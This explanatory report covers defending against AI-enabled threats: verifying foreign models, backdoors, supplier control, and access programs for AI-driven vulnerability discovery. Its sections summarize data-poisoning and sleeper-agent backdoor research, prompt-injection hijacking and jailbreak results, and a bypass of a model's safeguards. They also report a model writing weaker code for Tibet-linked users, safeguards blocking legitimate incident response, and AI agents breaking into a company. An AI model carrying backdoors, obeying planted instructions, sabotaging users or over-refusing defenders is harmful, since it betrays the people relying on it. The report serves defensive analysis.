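Buterin has proposed an emergency brake that would also work without AI. A chip in industrial AI hardware would let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies. By withholding their signatures, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. They would not have to work out which AI was dangerous, because the signatures would authorize every machine or none. But the brake would also stop AIs that were helping with defense, and people would have to trust the chips and the three bodies.

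### How AI can still get in

A defense can run without AI and still depend on AI for its design, manufacture or installation. In the world of *AI 2027*, Buterin expects AI to install the lamps and filters. A disloyal AI might leave gaps around the filters so that air leaks past them. Inspectors could detect the leaks with a particle counter. If 5% of the filters were faulty, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty filter. Unlike backdoored software, a plain filter also works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

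Putting an AI in control of these defenses adds ways for them to fail. The lamps in the Danish trial switched on and off on a schedule that kept people's exposure within safety limits. If an AI set that schedule over a network, it could leave the lamps off or run them for too long. An AI that manages a building's energy use might also reduce ventilation to save money, and people would not see the extra virus in the air. A mechanical timer or a fixed minimum fan speed would prevent most of this, but the building would use more energy.

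Defenses that run without AI may also depend on it for their supplies. The filters in the English trial needed replacing every year, so a care home with no spares would need new ones from the factory and its delivery system within 12 months. If those ran on AI, a failure or deliberate disruption could leave filters to wear out without replacements. Keeping two years of spares would give people time to restart production by other means.

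AI can also influence which defenses people choose. When Kaufman argued against putting ultraviolet lamps in air ducts, he asked three AI models what share of their indoor time people worldwide spend in buildings with ducts. Their ranges fell between 6% and 20%. Relying on such estimates is harmless in an online discussion, but a government planning a $100 billion program should use building surveys instead, because the models may share the same mistake.

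Login keys and manual controls can come to depend on AI in less obvious ways. If an AI help desk can register a new key for anyone who claims to have lost one, an attacker only has to fool the help desk. And if an AI runs a power station for ten years, the staff may forget how to run it by hand, so the station would need regular drills with the AI switched off.

Even without these problems, passive defenses take a long time to install. In October 2026, CHAIR (2026), a Canadian infection-control coalition, announced pilots of upper-room ultraviolet devices but had only signed letters of intent with the hospital authorities. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) says far-UVC still needs better evidence and agreed standards. Companies can already buy login keys, but a country that waits for a pandemic before buying filters for its schools may not get them in time.

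Passive defenses also leave some attacks uncovered. Clean air does little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. Buterin acknowledges that his biological measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognize. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, complete victory in *AI 2027*, and that defenses against them are easier to imagine. But people would have to build those defenses in addition to his biological measures.

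## Knowing where a model comes from and who controls it

Governments that want AI to find flaws in their software or guard their networks will mostly use models that private companies trained, often in another country. A hospital can test a foreign air filter with a particle counter even if it knows nothing about the factory, but no instrument can do the same for an AI model. Governments need to know how much they can learn about such a model, and who could alter it or take it away.

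### What a government can check

Suppose the cybersecurity agency of a small European country wants an AI to review the code of the national tax system. It downloads an open-weight model, a set of large files containing billions of parameters.

The agency can check that nobody altered the model's files on the way from the developer. The developer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The agency recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. Changing even one parameter would change a hash. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way in 2025. But if one of the developer's employees planted a backdoor before the signing, the signature would still be valid. An agency that rents a model can't make this check because it never receives the files.

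The agency can also ask for a record of the training data and of any earlier models that contributed to this one. Even an honest developer's record is often incomplete. In Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese company DeepSeek states that it trained the base version of its V3 model only on web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add AI-generated text. But it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 may have learned from models that DeepSeek never chose to use, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a model can pick up traits this way.

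Outsiders can confirm that a program came from its source code by rebuilding it, but they can't easily do this for a large model. They would need all the training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Even then, small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic would usually produce different parameters.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The files are the ones the developer released | Whether the developer released a safe model |
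| Training records | What the developer says went into the model | Whether the record is true and complete |
| Testing | How the model behaves on the inputs tried | How it behaves when it meets a secret trigger |
| Control of the machines | Who can see the data, replace the model or switch it off | Anything already in the model |

The agency has the most control if it runs the model on its own servers with no internet connection. The model then can't send the tax code to anyone, and nobody outside can replace it. If the agency rents servers instead, some chips can produce a signed statement of which software they are running, but the agency has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Neither arrangement removes a backdoor, and a backdoor that stops the model from reporting a particular flaw works without an internet connection.

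### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

A dishonest developer could put a backdoor in its own model. Outsiders may be able to add one too, because developers train models on text from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for the largest models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish whenever it read a certain phrase.

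The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. It worked even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so that the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where they taught models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

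Reviewers would be unlikely to find so few documents by reading samples. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, equivalent to 155 million documents as long as the average poisoned one. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program that searched for gibberish would easily catch these poisoned documents, but an attacker with a different aim could write documents that look normal.

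The finding may not fully apply to defensive AI. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, whereas a saboteur would more likely want a scanner to ignore flaws in any file with a certain comment. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors that complicated, which might require more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. These limits matter less if the attacker is the developer, who can add as many poisoned documents as it likes and check that the backdoor survived.

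### Looking for a backdoor afterwards

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove such backdoors. Training the models against their own bad behavior sometimes made them respond more precisely to the trigger, so they behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

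Later work has been more encouraging. Another team at Anthropic found that a simple classifier could use these models' internal activity to predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But Anthropic had made these backdoors itself, and an adversary could try to design one that such a classifier would miss. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model that it had trained to have a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. A government that merely rents a model can also only send it prompts.

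In early 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts memorized text and tests whether any of it acts as a trigger. Microsoft cautioned that this works best for backdoors that always produce the same output. It would probably work less well on a model backdoored to leave one flaw out of a security report, because the model would write something different each time.

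There is also a mathematical reason not to expect a perfect test. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of outside testing will reveal. The trigger works like a digital signature, so only someone with the secret key can create an input that activates the backdoor. Inspecting the parameters might reveal more, but Goldwasser's team showed that this would not help for some simple kinds of model.

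The agency can still make triggers harder to deliver. Before the model reads the tax software's code, a small program could delete the comments and rename the variables. The agency could then compare the model's reports on the original and altered versions, and an engineer would investigate any flaw that appeared in only one. Many of these differences would not come from a trigger, because models often miss a flaw on one attempt and find it on the next. A trigger could also lie in the structure of the code, which the program would leave unchanged.

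### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published some of the most detailed government tests of foreign models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

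An AI that guards a network has to read text from strangers, so the hijacking result would make R1-0528 a poor choice for that job even if DeepSeek's intentions were good. The test did not show that DeepSeek had planted anything in the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a much broader claim than a comparison of one Chinese company with two American ones can support. In a later assessment, CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, appeared harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. An agency choosing a model should therefore look at that model's results instead of assuming that all models from one country are equally weak.

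The language of a test can also affect its results. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Testers who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CrowdStrike, the company behind the 2024 outage, reported a related effect in November 2025. It gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied the description of who the code was for. When the prompts contained no politically sensitive words, about 19% of the code had severe security flaws. The rate rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was linked to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, the model often planned the program and then refused to write it.

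CrowdStrike described the increase as "up to 50%", meaning from 19% to a little over 27%. It tried more than 100 combinations of words, and the highest of that many results is usually partly luck. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's rules on speech might have had this side effect, and did not claim that DeepSeek had trained it to sabotage anyone. Either way, a Tibetan organization would get less secure software, and an ordinary test would not reveal the problem unless it mentioned Tibet.

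### The ban on Kaspersky

When tests cannot show whether a product is safe, governments sometimes ask who could give orders to its maker. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer and add new code through updates. The department reasoned that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, install malicious software or withhold important updates.

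The department didn't have to prove that Kaspersky had done any of this. Kaspersky objected that the decision rested on the political climate and theoretical concerns. It said it had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the department concluded that no such arrangement would be enough. Newspapers had already reported in 2017 that Russian hackers had used the software to obtain secret files from the home computer of a US National Security Agency worker. Kaspersky confirmed that its software had copied files from such a computer after detecting malware, but said it had deleted them and shared them with nobody.

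Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July 2024 and updates at the end of September. In September, its software removed itself from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some were still surprised. The replacement was meant to keep customers protected, but a hostile supplier could have used the same access to install anything.

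An open-weight model on the agency's own servers avoids some of these dangers, because it doesn't send data to its maker and changes only when the agency installs an update. Using the same model on DeepSeek's servers would be much more like using Kaspersky. Even the local model is harder to inspect than Kaspersky's software, though, because Kaspersky let outside reviewers read its source code and nobody can review a model that way.

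America's allies could apply the same reasoning to American suppliers. They have much less reason to fear sabotage by Washington than by Moscow, but US law still lets Washington restrict what American companies supply.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

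Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

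The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order took a tool away from defenders without denying attackers much. However, the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic.

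On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. As of June 30, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before, which hinders people who use the model to repair software.

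The disruption was probably mild because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. A health ministry that had relied on Fable 5 for a year would have faced more disruption. Some customers may also have depended on it without choosing to, since Greenberg Traurig notes that some business tools switch automatically to the latest model. Fable 5's customers had a few hours at most to find a replacement, compared with about three months for Kaspersky's.

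An account with a second American company might not have helped. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A foreign agency outside that group could have lost access to the newest models from both companies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military, too, has worried about depending on Anthropic. The company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department canceled its contracts and began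 removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic pointed out that the department also wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with calling the company a danger.

Hegseth had issued designations under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored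 the executive branch in three major cases. The case was still open in mid-November, and the upheld designation remains in force for now.

The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one of the two judges called the technology unpredictable and the other called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every large AI model, including any that the Pentagon might buy instead. The argument about Anthropic's restrictions applies more specifically to the company. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses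 of its product.

Anthropic answers that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. This is compatible with the Pentagon's concern, since a model can be too unreliable for a weapon while its supplier is too restrictive for an army. A contract could state exactly which uses the company may refuse, and running the model on military computers would prevent the company from switching it off remotely. But a model that the company has trained to refuse certain tasks may still refuse them there, perhaps including some that the contract allows.

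### Options for allied countries

In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan proposes that British defenders use leading foreign models for less sensitive work, and domestic or open models for secret code and essential infrastructure. His aim is for Britain to use the best tools without depending on them too heavily.

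Using foreign models gives a country the strongest tools soonest. But the supplier can raise prices or change its rules, its government can intervene, and its staff may be able to see the code the model processes. These risks are fairly small when the model is used to find flaws in open-source software, because the code is already public and patches that people have installed keep working even if access ends and the search stops. A rented model that monitors a network, however, stops protecting it when access ends.

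Building models at home would put the supplier under the country's own laws, but it is expensive, and Tuncdogan thinks Britain cannot compete with the largest companies in every part of the AI industry. Even the British government, which wants its planned Cyber Shield to be sovereign, expects computers under national control to be the smallest part of the country's AI computing. A domestic model can still be subject to foreign influence, because its developers may start from a foreign open-weight model, buy foreign chips and train on web pages that an attacker could poison.

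A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the maker or its government decides. The main drawback is weaker performance. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months, but CAISI included non-public tests and chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. In CAISI's tests on a set of difficult hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 scored 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A defender who used only the open model might therefore miss many flaws that an attacker with the stronger model would find. CAISI's report covered capability and cost but gave no results on hijacking or backdoors. Countries that distrust Chinese models can also choose open-weight models from elsewhere, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, though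 these may be less capable.

Using several suppliers protects against the loss of any one. This works best if the suppliers answer to different governments, but their models may still share blind spots. Each additional supplier is also another company that might see sensitive data. Tuncdogan suggests a British-controlled platform that could send each task to a suitable model, keep its own logs, divide the data so that no foreign supplier sees everything, and switch suppliers if one became unavailable. The platform itself would have to be trustworthy, because a mistake in it could send classified code to the wrong company.

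A replacement also has to work when the country needs it. The agency could switch off its main model for one day a month and rely on the backup, which would show how many flaws the backup misses and which tools stop working. Tuncdogan similarly wants organizations to run domestic tools alongside foreign ones and share the results with public bodies, so the government knows where to invest.

The agency reviewing the tax system might use an open-weight model for the secret parts of the code and a rented American model for the open-source parts. If it suddenly lost access to the American model, the review would slow down, but people could still file their taxes. If the agency had also let that model approve firewall changes, staff would have to start approving them by hand immediately.

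## Defense led by AI laboratories or spread among many parties

A leading AI laboratory can lend its strongest model to defenders it chooses, and everyone else benefits from the flaws they fix. This approach requires people to trust the laboratory. Alternatively, defenders can run their own tools, usually on weaker models, which requires people to believe that attackers, who can get the same tools, will not gain more from them than defenders do. An agency can combine the two approaches by renting an American model for public code and running an open-weight model on its secret code.

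### How Anthropic chooses defenders

Project Glasswing started in April 2026 with launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They could use Claude Mythos Preview only for defense, which included staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work.

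In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water and healthcare organizations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

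Choosing partners this way protects many people per invitation, but a hospital that serves a city of 200,000 would be unlikely to qualify. The hospital would still benefit when a partner fixed software it uses, such as Windows. The benefit might be smaller for its specialized medical software. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that language models do best on material resembling their training data, such as widely used open-source programs.

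Many people experienced at finding software flaws were also outside the program. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that outside researchers, mostly individuals who look for flaws in other companies' software, could use only public models, which were substantially weaker at this work. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

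Access has widened since then, despite the interruption that followed the US government's June directive. In August, Anthropic let companies with Enterprise subscriptions scan their code with Mythos 5. In October it combined Glasswing with a separate program for security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work, because the same skills can help an attacker. Approved defenders get fewer restrictions, in three tiers:

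| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

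Glasswing's members are moving to the Specialized tier. A volunteer maintainer can now apply for the Defense tier with a paid subscription and a photo ID, which answers much of the complaint about small projects. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), organizations must also confirm that they have certain protections, including phishing-resistant logins from December 15. A hospital whose staff share passwords probably needs help more than most, but it would have to fix its logins first.

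Members have to trust Anthropic as well as its model. Most must let the company keep records of their use, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the Specialized tier, so a European power company that wants this access also needs a foreign government's goodwill.

### OpenAI's program and the Hugging Face attack

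OpenAI set out to admit more people from the start, and in April 2026 it began expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and favors objective criteria such as identity checks. Yet OpenAI released its least restricted model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers. An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a security consultant, but not that they will use the model honestly.

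In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face's security team tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face said such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* adds that Hugging Face could run this model on its own machines, so it did not have to send any stolen passwords in the evidence to another company.

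OpenAI introduced two access tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes a layer of safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol for defensive work, and Daybreak Red also offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive requests, such as getting around a login check. Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2% for Daybreak Blue members, so Blue members still get almost none of the most dangerous help.

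Alex Goller of the security company Illumio thought Daybreak Blue fixed the problem Hugging Face had faced, but it does so only for defenders who join before they need it. A hospital that applied during an intrusion might wait days for an answer, but it could immediately use an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

### Should laboratories spend their AI labor on defense?

Even if laboratories choose their partners badly, there is a case for letting them lead, because a laboratory can run thousands of copies of its best model before anyone else has one as good. It can rent out this labor, use it to build better models, or put it into defense. Competition pushes it to build better models, since these give it still more labor. Supporters of a laboratory-led defense therefore want companies to commit a substantial share of their AI labor in advance to alignment research, security and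 protection against pandemics. A company could write the commitment into its charter or give a separate safety board control of that share.

A company that puts AI labor into defense could fall behind rivals that do not. Suppose one company reinvests all its AI labor in building better AI and doubles that labor every six months. A second company puts half its labor into defense, so its labor doubles only once a year. If the second company starts with four times as much labor, the first will catch up in two years. The defensive work might do a great deal of good in that time, but the less cautious company would then take the lead.

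Such promises are also hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team leading that research less than a year later.

Anthropic's security work shows that a laboratory can contribute to defense but still leave much undone. In October, the company began offering free scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect power grids and water systems. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

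Outsiders also cannot verify much of the record, as Schneier complained about Glasswing's early results. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but this total comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* adds that outsiders do not know how many false alarms the model raises before people filter its findings. Without that number, a small maintainer cannot estimate how much work a scan will create.

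### Buterin's case against a single protector

Buterin's objection to a dominant defender would apply even if its figures were perfect. He argues in *d/acc* that when attack is easier than defense, someone can present themselves as everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently. He warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk", while people who accept such a protector for the sake of safety assume that danger comes from the edges of society. He cites COVID-19, where research funded by major governments may have caused the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

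In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin applied this to AI, arguing that if people build one dominant AI and it turns out to be misaligned, they will have nothing left to stop it with. He expected such an AI to become closely tied to the military, which would make it harder to keep aligned. He thought defense is hopeless mainly when somebody gets far ahead and nobody else can keep up. He therefore thought it backwards to oppose open-weight models, as many people do, on the grounds that defense is hopeless unless a well-meaning group gets far ahead. He wanted AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, but did not think making the most advanced AI more capable was good merely because someone did it in the open.

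Buterin wrote both essays before Glasswing, and Anthropic has too many rivals to be the kind of protector he feared. But Glasswing does concentrate one kind of power in Anthropic, which holds details of thousands of unpatched flaws in software used around the world. Anthropic needs some of this information to warn maintainers, but a thief, a government with a court order or a disloyal AI could use the same list to attack. If 100 groups each scanned ten programs, a thief would have to steal from all of them to get an equivalent list, though some groups would probably have worse security than Anthropic.

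Kokotajlo shared the worry about a single dominant AI and agreed that hostility to open-weight models had become riskier. But he thought that having several companies near the frontier helps only if at least one of them has an aligned AI. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario and predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the loyal AIs before the misaligned ones can interfere.

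Tom Davidson thought Buterin's argument made a world in which only one company solves alignment much less frightening, because that company could protect people even if it were a few months behind its rivals. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading companies into one project. If each of four companies has an independent 30% chance of aligning its AI, at least one will succeed 76% of the time. A single project with the same chance would succeed only 30% of the time. However, similar training methods would make the four companies' results less independent, and a single project with no rivals could improve its odds by spending longer on alignment.

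### Can open models find the same flaws?

If cheap open-weight models can find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos, defenders need Anthropic less, and restricting access to Mythos withholds less capability from attackers. Several groups have tested whether these models can match Mythos, and their results depend heavily on how much help they gave the models.

The security company AISLE, which sells a rival system, published an early test in April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that small open-weight models recovered much of Mythos's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model's abilities. However, AISLE had isolated the relevant code for them, and finding a flaw in a page of suspicious code is much easier than finding that page in a program of a million lines. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the models only had to explain each flaw,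 and that AISLE acknowledged that writing a working attack might require a model like Mythos.

Another company, Semgrep, gave five models whole files and simply told them to find the vulnerability. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports eight tests on each model and classes two of the models as open-source. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* cites this experiment as evidence against the belief that anyone can match Mythos by asking a cheap model to look for security problems. Semgrep notes that an open model can still be worth using if it needs ten attempts but costs a tenth as much.

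*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos. The models were given the file to search but not the flaw's location within it. Claude Opus 4.7 found one flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, and only once. The open-weight model Kimi K2 submitted many candidates, but none matched any of the six flaws.

Older commercial models did better in another company's test. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced flaws in FreeBSD and in Botan, a cryptography library. Opus also reproduced a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Both models only partly identified the flaws in wolfSSL and the video program FFmpeg. Since Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.7, the different results probably come from how the testers set up the search.

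AISLE later built and publicly released a simple scanner that searches a whole program without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. FreeBSD's maintainers also confirmed some new bugs it found. This is stronger evidence than the first test provided, but the FreeBSD flaw may be easy to find, since models also found it in Vidoc's test and the six-flaw test.

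All tests with known flaws have another weakness, because the testers already know that each file contains a flaw. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) instead asked seven models to find any bugs they could in the core of Windows, using only the compiled program and not its source code. The best model, Sol, found 116 distinct bugs, and Claude Opus 5 found 56. The three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. Mythos was not tested, so the gap between open models and the most restricted ones may be larger.

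The open models still offered good value. DeepSeek's model found 19 bugs at about $11 each, compared with about $37 each for Sol. Its bugs were serious enough that reporting them would earn an estimated $68,000 in rewards, more than the 25 bugs found by Grok, a commercial model that cost 20 times as much to run. A small company that could not get a restricted model would be much better off with DeepSeek's than with nothing, but if an attacker had Sol, the company would have to worry about the many bugs DeepSeek's model had missed.

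### Attackers can download the same models

Open models catch up with older closed ones fairly quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and no company can close an attacker's account or see the attacker's prompts. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

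Restricting a strong model therefore gives defenders a head start, but only on flaws for which fixes are written and installed in time. By November, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If open models reach the level of Mythos Preview in early 2027, attackers will be able to use them to look for any flaws still unpatched. Releasing the strongest models openly from the beginning would have given defenders no head start, but keeping them closed for longer would help less and less once similar models were available elsewhere.

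Open models can also leave defenders less independent than they look. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each download the same model to watch their networks. No supplier can switch off all the copies, and the hospitals need not all install a bad update on the same day. But an attacker can download the model too and practice against it, and an attack that gets past one copy may work against all 1,000 hospitals unless they have other protections. If the hospitals were split evenly among five models with different weaknesses, the attack might work against only 200. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that in AISLE's first test the ranking of the models changed from one flaw to the next, which is weak evidence that different models have different weaknesses.

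### Giving people the results without the model

One way to combine the two approaches is to build a restricted model into products that return only a particular result. Anthropic has begun letting security companies do this with Mythos, reasoning that a model is most dangerous when someone can give it instructions directly. A hospital might receive a patch or an alert, for example, but could not ask for an exploit. This could let thousands of hospitals benefit from a model they would never get access to themselves.

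The hospital would then have to trust both the security company and the laboratory behind it, and might not realize how much it depended on one model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets companies including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products. All three are also Glasswing partners. A hospital that bought products from two of them, hoping that one would catch what the other missed, could end up with the same model in both. The hospital should ask each company which model its product uses and what happens if that model becomes unavailable.

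Hospitals could also run an open model themselves for part of the work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests using such models for first-pass filtering, drafting patches or analyzing private code that must stay in-house. It warns that a cheap model can raise the total cost if people have to check more false alarms. Suppose an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs four hours to check each report. If 80% of a model's reports are correct, finding 20 real flaws means checking 25 reports, which costs $10,000. If only half are correct, it means checking 40 reports, which costs $16,000. Even if the less accurate model were free to run, it would cost more overall as long as the other model cost less than $6,000 to run.

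### Laboratory discovery with independent checking

In another arrangement, the laboratory finds the flaws and other parties make every later decision. For example, Anthropic scans an open-source program and sends its maintainers a report with an input that makes the program crash. The maintainers reproduce the crash on their own machine and decide what to change. A second group, using a different model, looks for ways around the patch. Each hospital that uses the program then tests the new version on a few computers before installing it everywhere.

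Independent checking is especially valuable in widely used software. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) notes that curl has more than 20 billion installations. If Anthropic had been able to install its own fixes in curl, it could have changed billions of devices based on reports that curl's maintainers rejected.

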